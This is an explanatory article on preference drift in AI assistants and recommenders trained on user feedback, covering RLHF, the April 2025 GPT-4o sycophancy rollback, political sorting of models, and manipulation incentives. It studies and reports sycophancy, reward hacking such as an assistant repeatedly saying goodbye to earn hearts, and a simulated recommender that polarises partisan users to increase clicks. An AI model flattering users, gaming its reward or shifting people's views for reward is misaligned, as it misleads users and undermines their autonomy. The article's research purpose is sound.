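# Preference drift in assistants trained on user feedback, and what bounded-confidence models predict about it

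## An assistant that learns from the people it influences

In AI research, preference drift is a gradual change in what people think or favour, caused by using a system. It matters most when developers keep retraining the system on those same people's reactions, because each side can then change the other. Suppose a woman who leans towards capping rents asks an AI assistant whether her city should do it. The answer favours a cap, and she clicks the thumbs-up. The company trains the next version on her rating and millions of others, and that version agrees with users slightly more often. A month later she returns, a little surer of her view, and clicks the thumbs-up again.

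Users and the *learner* change each other. A learner is any system that its developers update from users' behaviour. It may be an assistant, which answers in language, or a recommender, which ranks existing items such as songs or news stories.

Drift requires only that the assistant influence its users, so even one that has not been updated for years could change their views. Training on user feedback, such as thumbs-up clicks, does not change anyone's views by itself. Drift reinforces itself only if users whose views have shifted give different feedback and that feedback changes the assistant's later answers.

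Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, wrote the two links down as coupled dynamical systems. Each user $i$ has an internal state $x^i_t$ at time $t$, for instance a taste or an opinion, and produces some behaviour $y^i_t$ that the system can record, such as a click. With $y^a_t$ for the system's output and $w^i_t$ for everything else that acts on the user,

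$$x^i_{t+1} = f^i(x^i_t,\, y^a_t,\, w^i_t), \qquad y^i_t = g^i(x^i_t,\, y^a_t,\, w^i_t).$$

The system has a matching pair of equations, with the users' behaviour as its input. It influences users through $f^i$. If $f^i$ does not depend on $y^a_t$, the system cannot influence its users, which is an unstated assumption in most recommender designs.

Their toy example shows why state and behaviour need separate symbols. At each step, a viewer's attention span halves and then increases by the quality of the last video. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. With attention at 2 and every video of quality 1, watch time stays at 2. If one video has quality 0.5, attention falls to 1.5, so the next video gets a watch time of only 1.5 even though its quality is 1, like the earlier ones. A recommender that uses watch time to measure a video's quality will score that video too low, because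 an earlier recommendation reduced the viewer's attention span.

Most empirical work studies either how assistants influence people or how they learn from people, but not both. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) noted that studies of AI influence on people mostly leave out how those people influence the AI in turn. They also noted that developers mistakenly treat preference data as an independent source of truth, although the model may already have influenced it, and that users mistakenly see the assistant as a neutral third party, although it has learned from people like them. Agreement between users and the assistant then looks like independent confirmation.

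### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers take a base model trained on large amounts of text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a rating, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

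People cannot rate every response that this takes. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how a person would judge a response. In the usual recipe, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each response a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores until the predicted chance of a person picking A over B,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

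fits the picks that people made. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 1 means about 73%. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the whole procedure: collect human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and train the assistant to score well on it. The formula has no term for why someone picked A.

In standard RLHF the judgments come from paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took them from users instead. People chatting with Meta's assistant could long-press a response to leave a heart, and did so on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with a heart to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. They used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. Users have no guidelines for when to leave a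 heart. Many hearts went to encouraging messages or friendly ones that closed a conversation, and others to factual answers that people took to be correct.

The change of source matters for drift because users' ratings train the same assistant that can influence their views. An annotator rates an answer on behalf of strangers and moves on, whereas the woman asking about rents rates an answer that may have just shifted her own view, and she will return to the system her rating helped to train. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company withdrew the update within days because of its *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

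Developers also decide whose feedback trains which output. Recommenders mostly fit each user separately, as Qiu and colleagues observe, while the makers of assistants mostly optimise one model for all users. *Personalisation* means fitting the output to one user or one audience. Training on *pooled feedback* means combining everyone's reactions to train a single shared system. This choice may determine whether a loop moves each user further in her own direction or moves all users towards the same point.

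### Opinions, preferences and where they end up

An *opinion* is a person's position on one question. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review of mathematical models of how opinions change in groups, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) write the opinion of person $i$ at time $t$ as $x_i(t)$. In models with continuous opinions, this value usually lies between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1. On rents, 0 could mean "never cap them" and 1 "cap them everywhere". The European Social Survey similarly asks people to place their view of European unification on a scale from 0 (it has already gone too far) to 10 (it should go further).

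To have a *preference* is to favour one thing over another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking for something. Opinion models usually represent a preference more simply, as a single opinion or a list of numbers for several tastes.

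A single number leaves out a good deal about a person's opinion. Someone at 0.5 may be indifferent to rent caps or badly torn over them. Some models replace the number with a probability distribution to capture this doubt, but most do not. The number also omits people's reasons, so a move from 0.4 to 0.6 looks the same whether good evidence or flattery caused it. Nor can it represent the preferences people have about their own preferences. Franklin and colleagues mention people who have racist instincts and wish they did not. The models are still useful for working out whether opinions converge or split, but these omissions limit what they can show about whether a change was good for anyone.

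*Induced drift* is the part of a change that would not have happened without the learner. If the woman's opinion on rent caps goes from 0.60 to 0.70 over a year in which the news alone would have taken it to 0.66, the induced drift is 0.04. Nobody can observe what she would have thought without the learner, so measuring induced drift always requires comparing her with someone else or using a model to estimate her opinion.

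Three terms describe the final distribution of opinions in a whole population. *Consensus* means that all opinions end at one value, *polarisation* that they end in two separate groups, and *fragmentation* that they end in more than two. *Sociophysics Simulations II* uses the same terms for one, two, or more than two surviving opinions. *Extremisation* means that opinions move towards the ends of the scale, however many groups there are.

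Two measures from Starnini and colleagues show the difference. Spread is the standard deviation, scaled so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means two equal camps at opposite ends. Extremeness is the average distance from the neutral point, here 0.5.

| Population | Groups | Spread | Extremeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions evenly spread from 0 to 1 | none | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Everyone at 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
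| Everyone at 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Half at 0.4, half at 0.6 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Thirds at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

If a population starts evenly spread and everyone ends at 0.9, it has reached consensus and become more extreme. If half end at 0.4 and half at 0.6, the population has polarised, but its members are on average more moderate than at the start. So evidence that an assistant makes people more extreme does not show that it divides them, and a remedy for division may fail to reduce extremisation or even increase it by gathering everyone at one end.

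The table also shows that spread is a poor guide to the number of groups, since the camps at 0.4 and 0.6 have far less spread than the even distribution with no camps. Starnini and colleagues doubt that any single measure of polarisation will be generally accepted. The term also needs care, because psychologists use "group polarization" to mean that the members of a discussion group all move further in the direction they already leaned. This is extremisation, and it often ends close to consensus.

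### Three changes that look alike in the data

Suppose a company finds that thumbs-up clicks on answers favouring rent caps have risen over a year. Users may have come to like rent caps more. Their views may also have stayed the same while their clicking habits changed, or different users may be clicking. Only a change in users' preferences can be drift, and even then the assistant may not have caused it.

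The preferences people express are easy to change. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people listen to songs on a custom-built music player and randomly assigned them different descriptions of how its algorithm learned their tastes. Those told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it relied mainly on listening time. Because assignment was random, differences in musical taste are an unlikely explanation. The participants were trying to steer the algorithm. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported doing so on real platforms, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many of the same kind. People who click thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer may think less about the consequences, so the effect may differ in size, but there too a change in clicks need not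 mean a change in preferences.

People also hold back or exaggerate for social reasons. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) therefore separates a person's inner attitude from the message they send to others, and links the two with a function. The classic averaging model sets the message equal to the attitude, as does the best-known *bounded-confidence* model, in which people respond only to views close to their own. In these models, people can't change what they say without changing what they think.

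The mix of users can also shift on its own. Among ChatGPT users whose names researchers could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. If one group likes a certain style of answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, and neither changes, a rise in the first group's share from 37% to 52% lifts the overall rate from 47.4% to 50.4%. A developer who looks only at the overall rate would think users' tastes had changed, and a reward model fitted to the newer data will shift too.

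Turnover can be far larger than that. *Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) studied about 872,000 posts and comments made between 2015 and 2021 on a Reddit forum about Brexit, divided into 27 periods. About 70% of users appeared in only one period, and fewer than 1% stayed active through three or more in a row. The paper concludes that the polarisation dynamics result much more from who stays than from users changing their minds. The finding that the remaining users hardly changed their positions is somewhat uncertain because a fairly weak classifier labelled the individual posts, but the turnover figures do not depend on those labels.

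A change in the mix of users can affect how an assistant is trained as well as confuse a measurement. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) is a theoretical study of competing services in which users divide themselves among providers while each provider retrains on the users it attracts. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a political version in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, drawing on an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the assistant Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If each company then trains on its own users, the models can move apart, which sorts the next round of users more sharply. This loop works through the choice of assistant, so it reinforces itself without anyone changing an opinion, and an outside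 observer could mistake it for drift.

Researchers can remove the effect of turnover by following the same people over time. If they also ask those people in private and don't train the assistant on the answers, people have much less reason to answer in ways meant to steer it. To show that the assistant caused any remaining change, researchers need a comparison group, ideally one assigned at random.

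### Three questions

Experiments can show whether induced drift happens within a conversation or over a few weeks of use. The two links are easier to test separately than together.

The long-term effects of the feedback loop between an assistant and its users may take years and many retrainings to appear, so most of what we can say about whether it leads to consensus, polarisation or extremisation comes from models. These models simplify people's opinions to numbers and the assistant to a rule for updating.

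Neither experiments nor simulations can settle whether preference drift is a failure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant's training has rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly and is truly content, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

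## How user feedback changes what an assistant says

Training on user feedback can turn a mild majority preference into something the assistant does almost every time, even when the reward model represents that preference perfectly. This happens in the last step of RLHF, when developers train the assistant to score higher on the reward model while keeping it close to its starting point.

### How a 60% taste becomes a 98% habit

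Suppose the assistant has two possible answers to the question about rent caps, one that agrees with the user and one that is blunter, and it gives each half the time. Users who see both pick the agreeable one 60% of the time. The formula that turns a lead in score into a chance of being picked is known as the Bradley-Terry rule. Run backwards, it gives the agreeable answer a lead of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

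An assistant trained only to maximise this reward would give the agreeable answer every time, because any lead at all makes it the better choice. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make the point with a split of 51 to 49, where the 49% would never get the answer they prefer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the mix of answers $\pi$ that maximises

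$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new mix has moved from the old one, and $\lambda$ is the price of moving. The best mix has a simple form,

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

so each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/λ). With only two answers, the odds of the agreeable one are its old odds times $1.5^{1/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 1$ and an even start, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the assistant gives the agreeable answer 60% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.1$ they are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and it gives that answer about 98% of the time.

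| λ | Agreeable answer, starting from 50% | Agreeable answer, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

Users have the same tastes in every row. The developer has only reduced the penalty for moving away from the starting model, yet the 40% who prefer the blunter answer now get it in about one in 60 conversations. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. The right-hand column shows that $\lambda = 1$ is not a safe setting either, because it reproduces the users' 60% only if the starting model was evenly split. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. It also assumes that users' tastes are fixed, so it doesn't cover a system that can earn reward by changing them.

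### When training favours agreement

The example assumed that people like to be agreed with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this preference makes a model endorse more of its users' false beliefs. Under light training, agreement rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. The rise is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the starting model agrees, so it is small if that model almost never endorses the false claim.

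Agreeing answers don't always get higher average rewards, even when people prefer them in most comparisons. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall. But the rewards follow the average log-odds, which is about $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$. The correcting answers therefore get the higher average reward, because people rejected the agreeing answer so strongly in the tenth pair.

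Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong suggestion to each of a set of factual questions, then had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority of them.

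A reward like this can favour agreement with the user without favouring either side of a debate. For example, it can score support for rent caps higher when the user supports them and opposition higher when she doesn't. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since raters favour what they already believe. That would make users' ratings a worse source of feedback than annotators' judgments, because nearly every thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Their experiments used ready-made reward models, so the conjecture is still untested.

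*User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models side with the user when the question involves neither facts nor flattery. In the test conversations, the user and the assistant gave conflicting values to the same letter, and the model had to say what the letter stood for. Fine-tuning two open models on standard preference datasets made them side with the user more, while fine-tuning them on worked reasoning had the opposite effect. Among commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 leaned most towards the user, at about 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-5 and the Claude 4 models leaned little or not at all.

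### What happens when hearts become a reward

Han and colleagues tested the whole process on people using Meta's assistant. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to the predicted heart, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts. The versions with weights of 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version that ignored them. Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain amounts to about 1.28 per thousand responses instead of 1.

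The assistant became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. People often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and when a message was unclear, the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by producing something that tends to accompany good ratings instead of giving better answers.

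The heart model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, a more worrying weakness for anyone who asks about politics or health. It also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely like being refused, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to make up for that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday the 27th. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

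In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company was already using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models how to apply its guidelines.

On 2 May OpenAI said that, besides the new reward for thumbs clicks, the update had included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

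A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main reward scores the blunter answer 0.3 higher, the thumbs signal scores the agreeable one 0.41 higher, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. If only the weight on thumbs changes, the agreeable answer appears 5% of the time when thumbs have no weight, 29% when they make up 30% of the total reward, and 63% when they make up half.

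OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials are judged partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, the same kind of feedback the model had just been trained on. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

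The two accounts establish that OpenAI trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and that the model became markedly more sycophantic, but not how much the clicks contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a model trained without the clicks but otherwise in the same way.

### What developers have said since

OpenAI continued to use user feedback, but said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, test for sycophancy before release, and hold back a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

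*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is a report by Meta's engineers on the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would carry on talking, but found these models unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the team writes that this reproduced the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT. Users also skipped the thumbs-up when the assistant asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the predictor learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions.

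The team therefore kept trained annotators as the main source of reward and used the predicted thumbs only to help choose good examples for fine-tuning. But this did not stop the team from optimising for what keeps users talking, because the annotators compared responses by how *engaging* they were and the team judged each new version by how much people used it. The share of responses with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over 15 versions.

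*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or in which the assistant made moral judgments or personal decisions for the user, got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having already adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted on the assistant's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, often with regret. The study could not show how the same people would have rated a different answer, so it doesn't prove that users preferred these answers because of their risks.

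Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented prompts designed to tempt the assistant into such behaviour. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not make the behaviour much more or less common. A curated reward model can therefore avoid most of the increase that raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would cause, but without reducing the behaviour.

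Research on user signals has continued. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a way to predict several kinds of user behaviour over several time spans, instead of a single like, so that developers can reward some and penalise others. It also describes methods that need no reward model, in which training moves the model toward what it would have written with hindsight. Without a reward model, developers have no separate score to inspect for signs of flattery.

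### Different audiences, different models

So far, one company has combined everyone's reactions to train one assistant. Törnberg and colleagues also tested what happens when each model learns from its own users, drawing on evidence that Republicans and Democrats choose different assistants.

They started with two copies of the same model and 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The model wrote eight candidate answers to each question. Fifty simulated users each picked a preferred and a rejected answer, based on each option's popularity within their party. One copy learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The training method, *direct preference optimisation*, adjusts a model using such pairs, without a separate reward model but with the same kind of penalty for moving away from the starting model. They set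 the penalty's strength to 0.1, the value that raises 60% to 98% in the example, although two passes through the data may not bring a model to that optimum.

On 160 questions that neither copy had seen, the two copies of each model chose different answers an average of 40.9% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12.1% for Mistral-7B and 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B, over five runs each. In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. Qwen's copies also disagreed on about a third or more of questions in whole policy areas left out of training. Gentler training had much less effect. In a matched comparison, Qwen's copies differed on 3.1% of questions and Mistral's on 3.8%.

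Some of this disagreement is chance, because training the same model twice on similar data can produce different answers. The main experiment had no pair trained on the same mix to measure this, but a smaller experiment gives a rough estimate. The team took a still smaller Qwen model and replaced increasing shares of each copy's partisan feedback with feedback drawn from the whole population. Disagreement fell from 31.9% with fully separate feedback to 21.3% with a quarter pooled, 16.9% with half, 10.0% with three quarters and 3.8% with full pooling. With full pooling, the two copies differed only by chance, so chance explains little of the original gap in this model. Each level of pooling had only one run, so the steady fall is more reliable than the exact figures.

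The team next simulated what happens when users choose among models and the models keep learning from whoever chose them. It had 5,000 users with political positions $x_i$ between −1 and 1, half of them clustered around −0.4 and half around 0.4. Four models started near 0. At each of 100 steps, a user chose model $m$, at position $z_m$, with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha|x_i - z_m|}$, where $\alpha$ measures how much political fit matters. The model then moved towards the average feedback $\bar f_m$ from its audience:

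$$z_m(t+1) = z_m(t) + \eta\,[\bar f_m(t) - z_m(t)] - \kappa\, z_m(t).$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and $\kappa$ ($\lambda$ in the original) is the pull back to a shared neutral point. In the standard setting, with $\alpha = 4$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, small initial differences grew. A model that started slightly to the left attracted more left-leaning users, learned from them and moved further left. Starting and final positions had a correlation of 0.974, so chance differences at the start largely determined where each model ended up.

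Differences did not always grow. They did so when users cared enough about political fit and models responded strongly enough to feedback compared with the pull to neutral. The equations give a rough threshold. When the models are still close together, a model's audience leans away from neutral by about $\alpha d$ times the average distance of users from 0, where $d$ is how far the model sits from the average model. That average distance is about 0.41 here, so differences grow if

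$$0.41\,\alpha > 1 + \frac{\kappa}{\eta}.$$

In the standard setting, this means $\alpha$ above about 2.9. Raising $\kappa$ to 0.05 raises the threshold to about 4.9, which is why the stronger pull held the models together at $\alpha = 4$. The experiment on human choices doesn't settle whether real users are above or below the standard threshold. Its results fit values of $\alpha$ from about 1 to 4, depending on how politically different people perceived the assistants to be.

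The models also stayed much closer together when the simulation broke the link between each model and its own audience, either by giving every model the average feedback of all users or by shuffling feedback between users before training. They moved further apart when users tended to return to the same assistant.

The models move apart in this simulation, but each user's position is held fixed. The simulation therefore can't show what would happen if users moved towards the assistant they chose.

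Törnberg and colleagues present their experiment as a test of a possible mechanism, not an estimate of what is happening in the market. The feedback was synthetic, and the 90/10 split was deliberately strong. All simulated members of a party ranked the answers the same way, which erased the disagreement within real parties. The same survey data supplied both the feedback and the measure of political direction. Nobody has yet shown that people would notice the differences between these trained copies and choose between them accordingly.

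### Agreement without retraining

Pooling keeps models from drifting apart, but one shared model can still give different people different answers. Törnberg and colleagues also trained single models on an even mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each example labelled by the user's party. Changing only the label then changed Mistral's answer on about 19–24% of new questions and Qwen's on 3–4%. Once a model has learned to agree with whoever is asking, it needs only a clue to that person's views, which a long conversation or a stored profile can supply without further training.

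For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State had 38 American students put their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks. Each student asked about 90 questions in one continuous conversation. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with no history, with the full conversation, or with a short profile distilled from it, and used another model to judge whether the advice was too agreeable. The profile raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, it was the full conversation that raised agreement, by 25%. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

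Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after an artificial conversation that contained no information about the user. Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports a suggestion from one of the researchers that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

Jain and colleagues had participants rate how well a model's explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Conversation history brought the explanations closer to a participant's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly. Participants judged that Claude Sonnet 4 had inferred the views of 45% of them somewhat accurately, and GPT-4.1 Mini those of 71%. Correct inferences were associated with a rise in ratings of about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. These figures are rough because the study had only 38 participants, but it makes sense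 that correct inference mattered, since a model can't adapt its explanations to views it hasn't identified.

Larger audits have used simulated people. *AI Pandering* (2026) had language models play users of varied politics, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without ever stating their ideology. The assistants moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to left- and right-wing personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared early in conversations and was strongest for the most extreme personas. Scripted personas may reveal their politics more clearly than ordinary people do, so these figures may overstate how often assistants do this in everyday use.

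Mirroring varies between assistants and between versions of the same one. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked several assistants about gun control at the end of conversations about abortion. Only Grok's answers on guns followed the position on abortion that the user had identified with. The audit also ran identical scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, and found differences in which users they answered and what they told them. For example, Grok 4.3 was more likely to answer conservatives. The audit doesn't show why the versions differed, because a change in user feedback and a decision by the company would look the same from outside. Attributing such a shift to users would require access to the assistant's training data.

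## When influencing the user becomes a way to earn reward

So far, the analysis of training has treated users' tastes as fixed. If an assistant's answers can change those tastes, training may reward it for changing them, even though nobody asked for that.

Suppose the woman who asks about rent caps enjoys one-sided answers. Training makes such answers more common, and a year of reading them hardens her view. That change is a side effect, because the answers earned reward by pleasing her when she read them and would have earned just as much if her view had never changed. Suppose instead that she likes a one-sided answer slightly less than a balanced one, but that reading it makes her easier to please. If training counts her later satisfaction, the one-sided answer earns more because it changes her. More training can then make the assistant better at changing her, whereas in the first case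 it makes the assistant better at pleasing her as she is.

### A two-step example

Serving the woman as she is gives a satisfaction of 0.6 each time. A nudge gives only 0.5 now, but changes her so that her satisfaction is 0.9 from then on. A learner that counts only one step serves her, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, but one that counts two steps nudges her, because 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 is more than 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

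Nudging can increase the learner's expected reward even if some nudges fail. If a failed nudge reduces reward by 0.1 once and leaves the user otherwise unchanged, the break-even success rate falls quickly as the learner optimizes reward over more steps.

| Steps counted | Total from serving | Total from a nudge that works | Success rate at which nudging breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | never |
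| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 33% |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 8% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 4% |

The assistant can learn to nudge her without intending to manipulate her or representing her preferences. Its answers vary at random, so a few happen to nudge her. Conversations that contain those answers score 1.4 instead of 1.2, and training makes answers that precede a high score more likely. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) concludes that long-horizon training gives recommenders a direct incentive to manipulate users.

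### How a short-sighted learner can acquire the incentive

The obvious remedy is to count only the reward from one step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this can fail. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as when a recommender changes users' interests or drives some users away. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited training. Changing the training procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

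One test of this used a small game in which a learner either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. Constant cooperation averages 0 points a step and constant defection averages −0.5, but a learner that counts only the current step should always defect. With ordinary training, the learner nearly always did.

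The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*. Many copies of the learner train side by side, and at regular intervals the procedure replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Copies that tended to cooperate scored higher because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so the procedure multiplied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although each copy still learned only from its immediate reward.

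One short-sighted method, the standard algorithm Q-learning, failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when scores were higher. It therefore credited the current action with a benefit that the previous one had produced.

Companies that make assistants have outer loops too, since OpenAI and Meta both choose between versions of a model partly by how people respond to them. If a trial lasts long enough for a model to change its users, choosing the version they respond to best can favour influence that no single training step rewarded. It is not known whether this has happened in any company's trials.

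Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article raised users' interest in its topic, so some drift was certain, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also moved faster and further, and the audience usually shrank to a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so tests on weak learners may miss it.

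The proposed fix was to rotate learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from the changes it causes. This worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender. The aim was to remove the reward for changing people, not to reward the system for keeping them as they are. A system rewarded for keeping people as they are might withhold a good argument because it could change someone's mind.

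### A recommender that polarises its users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a test for whether a recommender's influence on users is rewarded or a side effect. The test compares the trained recommender with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect users' preferences. If the two ever recommend different things in the same situation, the trained recommender *exploits* user tampering. Tampering is only *learnable* if changing users' preferences would raise the reward, whether or not the recommender learns to do so.

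They then trained a recommender in a simulation where tampering with users increased its reward. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for each click. The strong left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Seeing articles from the opposing side raised partisan users' chance of clicking their own side's articles, up to 75%.

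The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of each session identifying which side the user was on. It then mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked, and spent the second half on articles from the user's own side. A rough estimate shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing the strong left-wing user seven right-wing articles loses about 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 clicks. If those articles bring her up to the limit, the next 15 left-wing articles get 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra clicks. Opposing articles had no such effect on the centrist, and the recommender showed that user articles matching their existing tastes. It also used the polarising strategy on partisan users who had not appeared in training.

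A much simpler recommender earned about as much reward by choosing at random for ten steps and then sticking with the most-clicked source. Tampering was therefore hardly necessary for a good score, but repeated training runs kept producing it. The researchers had built the polarising effect into the simulated users, loosely following studies of social media, so the simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect, but not how large the effect is in people.

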